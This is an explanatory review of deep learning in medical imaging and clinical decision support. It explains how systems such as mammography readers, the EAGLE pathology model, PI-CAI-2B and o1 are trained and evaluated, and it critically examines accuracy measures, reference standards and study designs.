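# Deep Learning in Medical Imaging and Clinical Decision Support: Diagnostic Gains and the Evidence Needed for Clinical Use

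## How these systems work and how their accuracy is measured

Deep learning is a form of machine learning in which a neural network learns from examples to sort cases or predict events. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with many adjustable weights. Medicine uses deep learning mainly to read images: mammograms, chest X-rays, CT and MRI scans, photographs of the retina, and slides of stained tissue. Deep learning and older statistical methods are also used in clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician a prediction, warning or recommendation about a particular patient.

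Computers were already used to measure medical images before deep learning. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* (Missaoui, Saadaoui et al., 2026) describes an approach that emerged in the mid-2000s, in which researchers outlined a tumour on a scan, computed a fixed list of descriptors of its brightness, texture and shape, and passed the list to a conventional classifier. Many of the descriptors turned out to vary with slice thickness and other scanner settings unrelated to the tumour. Convolutional neural networks take the pixels as input instead of a fixed list of descriptors, and learn during training which patterns to use.

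### Three families of system

Image readers take a picture and return a finding, usually with a score attached. Most of the clinical evidence concerns them.

Risk models estimate the probability of a disease or a future event from a patient's record, laboratory values or heart trace. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) mention a deep network designed to detect atrial fibrillation, an intermittent disorder of heart rhythm, from electrocardiograms that show a normal rhythm. Other models, reviewed in *Before Sepsis Strikes*, estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after major abdominal surgery. Some risk models are deep networks and many are ordinary regressions, but the same measures of accuracy apply to all.

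Large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on text and often images, comment on notes or answer clinicians' questions. *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, for instance, gave LLMs standardised summaries of patients with gum disease and compared the stage and grade they returned with specialists' judgement. Because an LLM's output is usually prose, someone has to convert it into a category before it can be marked right or wrong.

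### From mammogram to flag

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how an image-reading system is developed and tested. The team gathered 1,193,197 mammography examinations of 453,104 women from eight sites in Germany's national screening programme. Vara, a Berlin company that employed several of the team, funded the study. The researchers set two sites aside and randomly assigned 70% of the women from the other six to training, 15% to validation (the data developers use to adjust settings) and 15% to testing. Splitting the data by image instead of by woman could have let a network do well on a woman's later mammogram simply because it had been trained on her earlier one.

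Examinations were labelled positive if a biopsy had confirmed cancer and normal if the woman had a clear follow-up screen at least 24 months later. In positive examinations, radiologists with access to the pathology report drew a polygon around each suspicious region.

The network was convolutional. Such a network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Early layers respond to edges and spots, later layers to combinations of these, and the last layer produces a score between 0 and 1. Training then repeats one step many times: the program compares the score with the label and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. *Applying Data-driven Imaging Biomarker in Mammography for Breast Cancer Screening* contains a plain account of this loop. A common measure of the error, with y = 1 for cancer, y = 0 for no cancer and p for the score, is

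loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

A cancer with a score of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the training loss, and a cancer with a score of 0.1 adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes change the model's weights most.

A vision transformer, the main alternative, uses the same training loop. It cuts the image into small squares, turns each into a list of numbers, and computes at every layer how much each square should draw on each of the others, so distant parts of the image can influence one another from the first layer.

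A mammography examination has four images, two of each breast, and women often have earlier examinations on file. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that in the commercial Vara system, which German screening sites later used, another model combines the scores of the current and earlier images into one score for the case.

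A threshold determines which scores lead to a flag. Leibig and colleagues used the validation data to choose the threshold at which the network would find 86% of the cancers, the same share as a single radiologist. On test data from the same six sites, the network found 84.2% of cancers and correctly cleared 89.5% of healthy women, compared with 85.7% and 93.4% for the radiologist, so on its own it performed somewhat worse. Results were similar at the two sites held back from training (84.6% and 91.3%), which is evidence against shortcut learning, where a network relies on some feature that goes with cancer at particular sites but is not a sign of it.

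These sensitivities are relative because the dataset included only cancers found by screening. The denominator is the number of cancers that at least one of two radiologists detected, so it excludes cancers that both missed.

The team also tried using two thresholds. The software cleared women who scored below the lower one and raised an alarm for those above the upper one, and a radiologist assessed the rest. Sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher than the radiologist's, and specificity was 1.0 point higher. But the researchers computed these gains from past decisions, assuming that radiologists would accept every confident output of the software.

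### Tissue slides and foundation models

A digitised pathology slide is far too large for a network to process in one pass, so software cuts it into tiles. In *GigaPath-Flash and GigaTIME-Flash* (2026), the largest slide in one benchmark produced 31,469 tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, or about two billion pixels. The label usually applies to the whole slide, and nobody has marked which tiles contain the evidence for it.

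Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, built a system called EAGLE that handles this in the usual way. It estimates from an ordinary stained slide whether a lung cancer carries a mutation in the *EGFR* gene, which determines the choice of first drug. A vision transformer with 1.1 billion weights converts each tile into a list of 1,536 numbers. A second, small network gives every tile an attention weight, and the system takes the weighted average

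z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₖhₖ

where h is a tile's list of numbers and the weights a are positive and add up to 1. A final layer converts z into a probability. Training adjusts the attention weights along with everything else, so tiles that help to predict the mutation come to count for more. High attention marks a tile as influential and does not say in which direction. In one sample that was mostly blood, the weights picked out the few scraps of tumour correctly and the score still came to only 0.43, although the mutation was there.

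The tile encoder in EAGLE began as Prov-GigaPath, a public foundation model. Developers first train a foundation model on a very large, varied collection of images, generally without diagnostic labels, and then adapt it to particular tasks. One way to train without labels is to hide parts of an image and have the network reconstruct them. Another, contrastive learning, trains the network to produce similar numbers for two altered copies of the same image and different numbers for different images. *Vision Foundation Models in Radiology* (Vergara-Richart, Rafael-Palou and colleagues, 2026) found 67 peer-reviewed studies of such models for radiology; 48 used label-free methods of this sort, and 53 used transformers.

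Developers adapt a large network in one of two main ways. In fine-tuning, they continue training some or all of its weights on labelled examples of the new task, as 45 of the 67 studies did. Campanella and colleagues did this with 5,174 slides, using 24 high-end graphics processors for a little over nine hours. Developers can instead freeze the network and train only a small classifier on its output, which needs far less computing. *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) used this approach with a CT model, VoxelFM, which matched or beat four existing CT foundation models on tasks from classification to report generation.

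Foundation models reduce the number of labelled cases a new task needs, and most of the studies in the radiology review reported that they outperformed models built for one task. It is much less clear whether this advantage holds at other hospitals, because only 23 of the 67 studies explicitly tested across centres and only four across scanners.

### Where the labels come from

A system's accuracy is always measured against a reference standard, the best available answer for each case. For cancer, the standard is normally a biopsy, with follow-up to confirm negative results. For EAGLE, it was genetic sequencing of the same tissue block. Many chest X-ray findings have no such test, so the reference standard is radiologists' judgment.

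Radiologists often disagree about what an image shows. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had two separate panels of three radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is none and 1 is perfect. Agreement between two individual readers was 0.51 for fractures and 0.18 for lung nodules. Agreement between the two panels' majority votes was higher, at 0.64 and 0.37. Discussion within each panel improved agreement on fractures, because one reader would spot a fracture and the others would then accept it, but it did not help with nodules. A system could therefore agree perfectly with one panel on nodules and look mediocre against the other. Developers often use fewer graders than a panel. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 167 datasets used to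 test eye-image software and found that 29 had a single grader, 43 had two, 41 had three or more, and the rest did not state a number.

The largest chest X-ray collections take most of their labels from a cheaper source, the written reports. According to *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset*, programs extracted most of the labels in ChestX-ray14 (112,120 images), CheXpert (224,316) and MIMIC-CXR (371,920) this way. How well this works depends on the question. *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* found 97% agreement between text-mined labels and an expert consensus on 1,344 films. Grading the amount of fluid around the lung is harder. In *Deep transfer learning to quantify pleural effusion severity in chest X-rays*, the mined grade differed from a physician's reading of the film in 11% of 200 cases. Reports can also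 be incomplete, since radiologists tend to leave out findings that do not matter for the patient, as *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* points out.

During training, a network learns label errors along with the correct labels, and errors in the test labels distort its score. For *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset*, two radiologists checked the automatic labels of 1,000 reports. The labelling program had found 67% of the mentions of pneumonia, and 89% of its pneumonia labels were right. If the reports were correct, an image reader that never made a mistake would appear to miss 11% of pneumonias when scored against the automatic labels, and a third of its flags would look like false alarms. A network that had learned the labelling program's errors could score higher than this perfect reader.

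### The measures

Once a threshold is set, every case falls into one of four groups: true positives (TP, diseased and flagged), false negatives (FN, diseased and not flagged), false positives (FP, healthy and flagged) and true negatives (TN, healthy and not flagged). Van Calster and colleagues use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability, before surgery, that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 578 women, 414 of them correctly, and missed 20 cancers.

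| Measure | Formula | ADNEX at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 414 / 434 = 95% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 296 / 460 = 64% |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 414 / 578 = 72% |

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated separately for patients with and without the disease, but nobody knows which group a patient belongs to when the result arrives. Positive predictive value is the proportion of flagged patients who have the disease, so it estimates what a patient wants to know after a positive result, which is how likely they are to have it.

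All three change with the threshold. The AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on any one threshold:

AUC = probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91, so in about 91% of possible pairs of one woman with cancer and one without, the woman with cancer had the higher score. The AUC measures only ranking. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91 but put every woman below the 10% threshold, even one almost certain to have cancer.

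Calibration is the property such a change would destroy. A model is well calibrated if, for any predicted risk x,

share of patients with the disease, among those with predicted risk x = x

A simple overall check of calibration divides the number of observed cases by the number expected, which is the sum of the predicted risks. For ADNEX the ratio was 1.23, with 434 cancers observed and about 353 expected. The model ranked patients well, but its predicted risks were too low overall. Refitting the probabilities to local data can correct the risks without changing the ranking. The article *Calibration* describes this aspect of performance as often overlooked, and *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, on appendicitis in children, finds that the AUC is the dominant measure there too.

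The threshold is a medical choice as much as a statistical one. Operating on everyone above 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one, that is, treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary operation. Net benefit builds this exchange rate, for a threshold t among N patients, into a single figure:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

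The net benefit of ADNEX is 0.44, compared with 0.43 if all 894 women had extensive surgery. The AUC of 0.91 does not show how small this gain is.

### A screening example

Almost half the women in the ovarian study had cancer, but very few women who attend screening do, which greatly changes the calculation. Suppose 100,000 women attend, 700 of them have breast cancer, and the screening process has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98.5%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rates of 80.5% and 98.5% for radiologists working with AI in Sweden, not for software alone.

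Among 100,000 women, 700 of whom have cancer, the process finds 80% of the cancers, or 560, and misses 140. It also wrongly flags 1.5% of the 99,300 healthy women, or about 1,490. In total it flags about 2,050 women, so the positive predictive value is 560 / 2,050, or 27%. Nearly three out of four flagged women are healthy, even though the process clears 98.5% of healthy women.

The general formula, with prevalence standing for the share of people who have the disease, is

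positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

With the same sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value rises to 80% in a clinic where 7% of patients have cancer and falls below 4% in a population with 70 cancers per 100,000. Small differences in specificity matter just as much. At the two outside sites, Leibig and colleagues' network alone had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%. At those rates, it would correctly flag about 590 of the 100,000 women and falsely flag about 8,600, a positive predictive value of 6%.

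Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, is nearly useless when a condition is rare. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* warns that a model can then reach high accuracy by giving every patient the majority answer. In the screening example, flagging nobody would be correct for 99.3% of women, compared with 98.4% for the screening process that finds 560 cancers.

### The ladder of evidence

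Studies with very different designs can use the same accuracy measures, and how far to trust the results depends on the design. EAGLE was tested in the first three designs, and its results illustrate them.

An internal test uses held-out cases from the same source as the training data. EAGLE had an AUC of 0.847 on 1,742 slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, which also supplied the training slides. External validation uses patients from a hospital, region or period that supplied no training data, so it tests the system under dataset shift, a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it is used on. EAGLE's AUC was 0.870 over four outside collections, and its lowest was 0.772, on 95 slides from a Swedish hospital.

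Both designs use stored cases that someone has selected. A prospective accuracy study applies a finished system to patients as they arrive. For four months in 2024, Campanella and colleagues ran EAGLE on new samples in a "silent trial", comparing its results with the laboratory's but keeping them out of patient care. The AUC was 0.890 on 197 samples. This was higher than in the internal test as a whole, probably because the silent trial included only samples from the original tumour, on which the internal AUC had already been 0.90. With two thresholds fixed beforehand, the software could have avoided up to 43% of the rapid genetic tests.

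An accuracy study shows only what a system could have done, because nobody acted on its output. In an experiment with clinicians, doctors judge cases with and without the system, and researchers record what changes, including any automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. In a randomised trial, patients are assigned at random to receive care with or without the system, so the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. Observational studies follow a system in routine use after hospitals have adopted it, often with far larger numbers of patients. They provide weaker evidence of cause and effect than a trial, because the patients or staff may differ between the places and years with the system and those without.

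Most published studies measure the software's accuracy rather than its effects on care. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) looked for peer-reviewed papers on 173 radiology products with the CE mark, which products need for sale in the European Union, and found none for a third of them. Among the 421 papers added since an earlier count in 2020, 57% measured the software's own diagnostic accuracy, 24% dealt with effects on clinicians' diagnoses, treatment, patients' health or costs, and 16% were prospective. The search ended in March 2023, before the large breast screening studies appeared.

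Studies differ in what they measure as well as in their design. Process measures record what clinicians do or find, such as cancers detected, minutes spent reading or tests ordered. Patient outcomes record what happens to health, such as death, complications or recovery. The number of rapid tests that EAGLE might save is a process measure, and Campanella and colleagues say that a trial in which its predictions guide treatment is still needed. Even a flawless randomised trial, if it counts only process measures, can show that care changed but not whether patients were better off. In breast screening, the extra cancers detected may include some that would never have caused harm, so researchers also count interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. A fall in interval cancers suggests that screening is catching dangerous tumours sooner. That is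 closer to a health benefit than a higher detection rate is, though measuring the effect on deaths would take many more years.

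## Studies that compare AI with clinicians on stored cases

Researchers can directly compare a finished model with clinicians by testing both on the same archived scans, slides or patient records. The correct answers are already known, so researchers can score both against this reference standard. The model outputs a number and a clinician usually answers yes or no, so a fair comparison holds one measure equal. For example, researchers may set the model's threshold to match the clinicians' specificity and then compare sensitivity.

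Studies obtain the clinicians' answers in one of two ways, and each has a problem that a larger sample does not fix. In a reader study, recruited doctors read the archived cases afresh, knowing that no patient depends on the result and often lacking the notes and earlier scans they would have at work. Other studies take the original decisions from the records. Those decisions affected real patients, but they also determined who had a biopsy, and so influenced the reference standard used to judge both the clinicians and the AI.

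### Early landmarks, 2016 to 2020

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, trained a convolutional network at Google on 128,175 retinal photographs. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness. The network had an AUC of 0.99 on each of two test sets, of 9,963 and 1,748 images. The reference standard was the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists. The individual ophthalmologists compared with the network had helped set that standard, which if anything favoured the doctors.

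*Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017) compared a network with 21 dermatologists. For each photograph, the dermatologists chose between reassuring the patient and proceeding to biopsy or treatment. The network's AUC was between 0.91 and 0.96 in three tests of 111 to 135 images each, and the average dermatologist had slightly lower sensitivity than the network at the same specificity. Every lesion had a biopsy result, so the tests left out the many spots that a dermatologist would dismiss at a glance. The dermatologists also could not touch the skin or ask whether the spot had grown.

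Campanella, Hanna and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical-grade computational pathology using weakly supervised deep learning on whole slide images*, trained models on 44,732 slides, using only the diagnoses in pathology reports as labels. The models' AUCs exceeded 0.98 for prostate cancer, a common skin cancer and breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. No pathologists reread the slides for comparison. The team calculated that a pathologist could skip 65% to 75% of slides without missing a cancer.

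Two mammography papers from early 2020 came to different conclusions. McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, compared a Google system with the original decisions on 25,856 British and 3,097 American women. The system had fewer false positives (by 1.2 percentage points in Britain and 5.7 in the United States) and fewer false negatives (by 2.7 and 9.4 points). It also outperformed all six radiologists in a separate reader study. Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms*, ran an open competition and tested the winning program on 166,578 Swedish screening examinations, including only 780 cancers. At the radiologists' sensitivity, the program's specificity was 81.2%, compared with 98.5% for the radiologists, which would mean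 more than ten times as many false alarms in a screening programme.

*A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases from medical imaging* (Liu, Faes and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 82 studies. Of these, 25 tested the software on patients from a different source than the training data, and only 14 of those tested clinicians on the same patients. In those 14 studies, deep learning and clinicians performed similarly, with pooled sensitivity of 87.0% and 86.4% and specificity of 92.5% and 90.5%, respectively. Because only four of the 82 studies gave clinicians the additional patient information they would normally have had, the result is weak evidence of how clinicians perform in an ordinary clinic.

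### Tomosynthesis and sets enriched with cancer

Many breast clinics have moved from flat mammograms to digital breast tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles and reconstructs the breast as a stack of thin slices. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 13 studies with 38,565 patients. Eight of them, with 12,555 patients, tested software on its own.

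| | Software alone | All radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Sensitivity | 88% | 83% |
| Specificity | 74% | 86% |
| Positive predictive value | 41% | 62% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although the gap in specificity is large enough to matter if it is real. An earlier meta-analysis (2023) had found software well ahead, at 0.90 against 0.79. Lyu and colleagues included about three times as many studies and did not find this advantage. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low for most measures and judged four of the eight evaluations to be at high risk of bias. Where a study reported several models on overlapping patients, they kept only the best one, which probably makes the average program look better than it is.

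The positive predictive values in the table are higher than they would be in screening because the test sets contain a much larger share of cancers. In the median study 26% of the patients had cancer, whereas in a screening programme the figure is well under 1%. Researchers enrich test sets in this way because a sample with the natural share of cancers would need tens of thousands of readings to include a few hundred of them. In the earlier example of 100,000 screened women, an AI program with the pooled sensitivity and specificity would find 616 of the 700 cancers and wrongly flag about 25,800 women, so its positive predictive value would be 2%, not 41%.

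Another weakness of the pooled figures is that they include results at thresholds no screening programme would use. Most of the studies did not report full counts, so Lyu and colleagues read some operating points off published curves, choosing the point with the best combined sensitivity and specificity. That choice weighs a missed cancer and a false alarm equally, which no screening service does.

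Enriched sets also change how people read, since a radiologist who knows that a batch contains many cancers tends to flag more cases. In *The "Laboratory" Effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had radiologists reread mammograms they had interpreted in practice, and the radiologists did worse in the experiment than they had in the clinic. The pooled specificity of 86% is far below the 98.5% of the Swedish radiologists in the 2020 competition. Different kinds of patient explain part of that gap, but some of it probably comes from the experimental setting.

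Software was significantly more sensitive only in the comparison with junior radiologists, 88% against 76%. This result comes from two studies with 310 patients in total, and 70% of the patients in one of them had a malignant tumour.

Some models perform worse than clinicians. Hall (2026), in *Study Reveals Mixed Results with Deep Learning Model for Breast MRI*, reported on a model that predicts the category radiologists assign to a breast MRI scan, from clearly benign to highly suspicious. In external validation, the model's AUC was more than 14% lower than the radiologists'.

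### Simulated triage in Norway

BreastScreen Norway, the national programme, uses double reading, so its archive holds two radiologists' decisions for every woman, along with a national record of cancers that appeared later. Moshina and colleagues ran a commercial program on 30,724 of its tomosynthesis examinations. Yao and Chae (2026) give the AUC as 0.93 in an editorial on the work, *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*. The calculation counted interval cancers as well as those found at screening, which makes it a harder and fairer test than one limited to cancers that radiologists had already seen. Giving the program the women's earlier scans made no significant difference to the AUC.

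The team then simulated a workflow in which the software reads first and only higher-scoring examinations go to a radiologist. Radiologists would have had about 70% less to read, and the programme would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, a much larger Norwegian study of ordinary mammograms, shows more fully what such a rule would do. It treated the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores as negative. That group contained 107 of the 5,977 cancers that screening had detected (1.8%) and 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers (34.5%). Radiologists had already cleared the women with interval cancers, so clearing those 625 again would have made nothing worse. The software might have helped catch the other 1,187, which had scores in the top 30%, but a radiologist would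 still have had to pick them out from about 305,000 examinations in that group.

RSNA's *AI catches one third of interval breast cancers* (2025) describes a similar finding for tomosynthesis. In one case, radiologists had read a 41-year-old woman's scan as negative, but ten months later she found a lump that proved to be an aggressive cancer. When researchers ran the software on the old scan, it marked the spot. A study of stored scans cannot show whether a radiologist who saw the mark at the time would have called her back.

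Simulations like these assume that radiologists would make the same decisions as before on the examinations left to them. In the large Norwegian archive, screening had found about 6 cancers per 1,000 examinations. After the software removed the lowest-scoring 70% of examinations, the rate among the rest would be about 19 per 1,000. With that caseload, radiologists might become more alert or recall more women, and the stored decisions reflect neither effect. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging*, a review, describes an influential Swedish simulation in which Dembrower and colleagues (2020) selected 547 women with cancer and 6,817 healthy controls, and concluded that software might halve radiologists' workload. Cancer was about ten times as common in this sample as in a screening programme, so any workload estimate depends on how the researchers weight the healthy women to match a screening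 population.

### Prostate MRI and the missing biopsies

The largest recent comparison outside breast imaging used prostate MRI. Radiologists score each suspicious area from 1 to 5 on the PI-RADS scale, and a score of 3 or more normally leads to a biopsy. They are looking for clinically significant cancer, which pathologists define by its appearance under the microscope (Gleason grade group 2 or higher).

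In 2024 the international PI-CAI consortium reported that an AI system detected prostate cancer on MRI better than a pool of 62 radiologists who read 400 scans from the Netherlands and Norway. The follow-up study, SCARLET-1, tested whether a successor would also perform well elsewhere. Saha, Bosma and colleagues published the plan in advance in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI* (2025) and trained the new model, PI-CAI-2B, on 18,371 examinations from 26 cities in 14 countries. Hall reported the results in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (October 2026). The model's AUC was 0.86 in 476 men with suspected cancer from an international trial, 0.89 in 1,108 men from a Stockholm screening trial and 0.84 in 390 men from a London one.

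The headline comparison was more favourable still. In the international group the model agreed with the standard-of-care diagnosis in 83% of cases, and radiologists in 67.4%. The protocol makes clear that the second figure does not come from radiologists reading those 476 scans. Saha and colleagues estimated it from the earlier 400-scan experiment, in which the average radiologist had agreed with the diagnosis in 89.5% of men with significant cancer and 58.1% of men without, and then adjusted for the 30% of men expected to have cancer in the new group:

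0.30 × 89.5% + 0.70 × 58.1% = 67.5%

The radiologists and the model also used different thresholds. The radiologists had to use PI-RADS 3, a cautious cut-off that catches most cancers but produces many false alarms, while the model used the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity. Saha and colleagues simulated the effect of this choice. A system with an AUC of 0.85 agreed with the diagnosis in 67.0% of cases at the radiologists' specificity and in 77.2% at the balanced threshold. Even a nearly perfect system, with an AUC of 0.99, reached only 69.9% at the radiologists' specificity. Much of the 15.6-point gap could therefore come from the threshold alone. The researchers concluded that the model was comparable to routine readings, not better.

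The team chose agreement as their main measure because so many biopsies were missing. Doctors do not normally biopsy a man whose MRI looks clean, so a third of the men in the international group had neither a biopsy nor follow-up to settle the diagnosis. The share was 67% in the Stockholm group and 59% in the London group. For these men, the reference standard was the consensus of at least two expert radiologists. The analysis therefore counted a cancer that only the model found as a false positive, and a cancer that both the model and the experts missed as a true negative. To calculate the AUC, the team filled in the unknown results statistically, starting from a 3% chance of significant cancer after a clean scan and adjusting it for each man's age and blood test. This is reasonable, but it makes the AUC depend partly on the assumed 3%. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, a separate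 validation in which software matched radiologists supported by a multidisciplinary team, calls for prospective studies that biopsy the software's findings separately.

Averages over such groups hide differences between them. At a stricter threshold, with a sensitivity of about 75% and a specificity of about 89%, the model would have found 26% more high-grade cancers in the Stockholm trial but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In the London trial, the same approach would have cut unnecessary biopsies by 19% and found about as many cancers. Measured accuracy also depends on the mix of patients. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance*, reported an AUC of 0.813 for a prostate program in 600 men, and a significantly lower one among those under active surveillance, who already have a low-risk cancer that doctors are monitoring.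 Telling a dangerous tumour from a known mild one is harder than telling it from a healthy gland, so a sample with many plainly healthy men will raise the AUC without any change in the software.

PI-CAI-2B also had less information than the doctors who made the standard-of-care diagnoses. It takes only images, while the doctors could consult the patient's history and their colleagues. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026) describes a plan to freeze the model's weights and train small added modules that take in clinical information, to see how much the history contributes.

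Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-driven Triaging Workflow for MRI-based Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, simulated a workflow on 400 examinations in which software diagnosed the 195 cases where its confidence was highest and radiologists read the rest. The software's sensitivity and specificity on those 195 cases were both 94.7%. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 89.5% to 99.9%, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about one cancer in ten.

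### Pathology foundation models

Direct comparisons with clinicians are rarer in pathology, because the pathologist's diagnosis is usually the reference standard. *A foundation model for clinical-grade computational pathology and rare cancers detection* (Vorontsov, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) describes Virchow, a model trained on about 1.5 million slides, and a general cancer detector built on it. The detector had an AUC of 0.95 across nine common and seven rare cancers, and 0.94 on the rare ones alone, which is notable because a conventional network would have had very few examples of them to learn from. The study compared the detector with other models. Its results show that the detector usually agrees with the recorded diagnosis, but not how often a second pathologist would.

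EAGLE, the lung cancer system, avoids this circularity because it was scored against genetic sequencing. But the relevant comparison is with the rapid laboratory test, since pathologists do not diagnose *EGFR* mutations from ordinary stained slides.

### General-purpose language models

Studies of LLMs usually use written cases. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, tested OpenAI's o1 series, models that work through intermediate steps before answering. The team, based mainly at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, began with 143 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model o1-preview included the correct diagnosis in its list in 78.3% of cases and put it first in 52%. Because the journal had published these cases, some may have been in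 the model's training data. The list included the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of cases from before the end of the training data and 73.5% of later ones. The difference is not statistically significant, but memorization may still have helped.

On five cases about how to treat a patient, o1-preview scored a median of 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using their usual resources, whose answers came from an earlier study. In a published response to the paper, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd argues that this 55-point gap does not cleanly show that the model is superior. On six classic diagnostic cases, o1-preview's lead over physicians fell just short of significance. It was also no better than physicians at listing the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

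The most realistic experiment, reported in the 2024 preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, used 76 patients from Beth Israel's emergency department. The researchers gave o1 and two experienced hospital doctors the text of each patient's medical record as it stood at three moments. The doctors were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency medicine. Two other physicians scored the lists of possible diagnoses without knowing who had written them, and could almost never tell. The table gives the share of patients for whom the list included the exact diagnosis or something very close.

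| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First examination by a doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, when staff have the least information, o1 was right for 51 patients and the two physicians were right for 42 and 38. By admission, the differences were no longer significant. The scorers gave the same mark only 54% of the time, so the reference standard was fairly unreliable.

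Using real records makes this a better test than using cases that doctors have tidied up for teaching, but the study still compares second opinions written after the event. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro pointed out that the task did not involve real-time decisions or managing patients. Wei Xing noted that the paper does not analyze which patients the model got wrong, so the model's errors might cluster among the elderly or people who do not speak English. Neither the model nor the two physicians could see or hear the patients. Doctors normally get much of their information that way, so the comparison may understate their ability.

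How researchers score the answers also matters. Rao and colleagues tested 21 LLMs on standardised cases. The models did relatively well on the final diagnosis but consistently struggled with the differential, the list of conditions a doctor should consider first, according to epocrates' *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (2026). The apparent conflict with the Boston result may come from scoring, because the Boston scale gives full marks to any list that contains the right answer, even if it leaves out other conditions that a careful doctor would want to exclude.

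Medical images have been harder for general-purpose models. For *Radiology's Last Exam* (2025), Datta and colleagues assembled 50 difficult X-ray, CT and MRI cases and asked for a diagnosis from the image. Qualified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, GPT-5 30% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 29%. Later that year Gemini 3 Pro reached 51% on the same cases, ahead of the trainees. The companies have released newer models since, so these scores describe only the models available in 2025.

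Results depend at least as much on the choice of cases as on the choice of model. In *Capabilities of GPT-5 on Multimodal Medical Reasoning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that the same GPT-5 scored more than 20 percentage points higher than doctors who had not yet qualified for a licence. Their questions were multiple-choice and included a written history with the image, and a model can answer some questions of that kind without looking at the image. By contrast, Datta and colleagues picked cases that would challenge a specialist and withheld the history.

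## Accuracy at new hospitals and on new patients

A model that matches specialists on one archive may be less accurate at another hospital. Researchers test for this with external validation, usually on stored cases, and with prospective accuracy studies. Prospective studies also include patients with blurred images or incomplete records, who have often been excluded from stored collections.

A study can be prospective or external without being both. The silent trial of EAGLE, the lung cancer system, was prospective but took place at the New York hospital that had supplied the training slides. A test on ten-year-old scans from another country would be external but not prospective.

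Researchers also use "external" for tests of very unequal difficulty. When a model is tested on later patients from the same hospital, the scanners, protocols, local population and reporting radiologists stay largely the same, and so do any quirks the model learned from them. A second hospital in the same network may share the record system and referral routes. An unrelated hospital is the strongest of the three tests because it changes all of this at once. *Performance of deep learning to detect mastoiditis using multiple conventional radiographs* tested detection of mastoiditis, an infection of the bone behind the ear, on patients from a later period and from a second hospital. Reading two X-ray views gave a significantly higher AUC than the front view alone in the later period, but at the second hospital the advantage was no longer significant.

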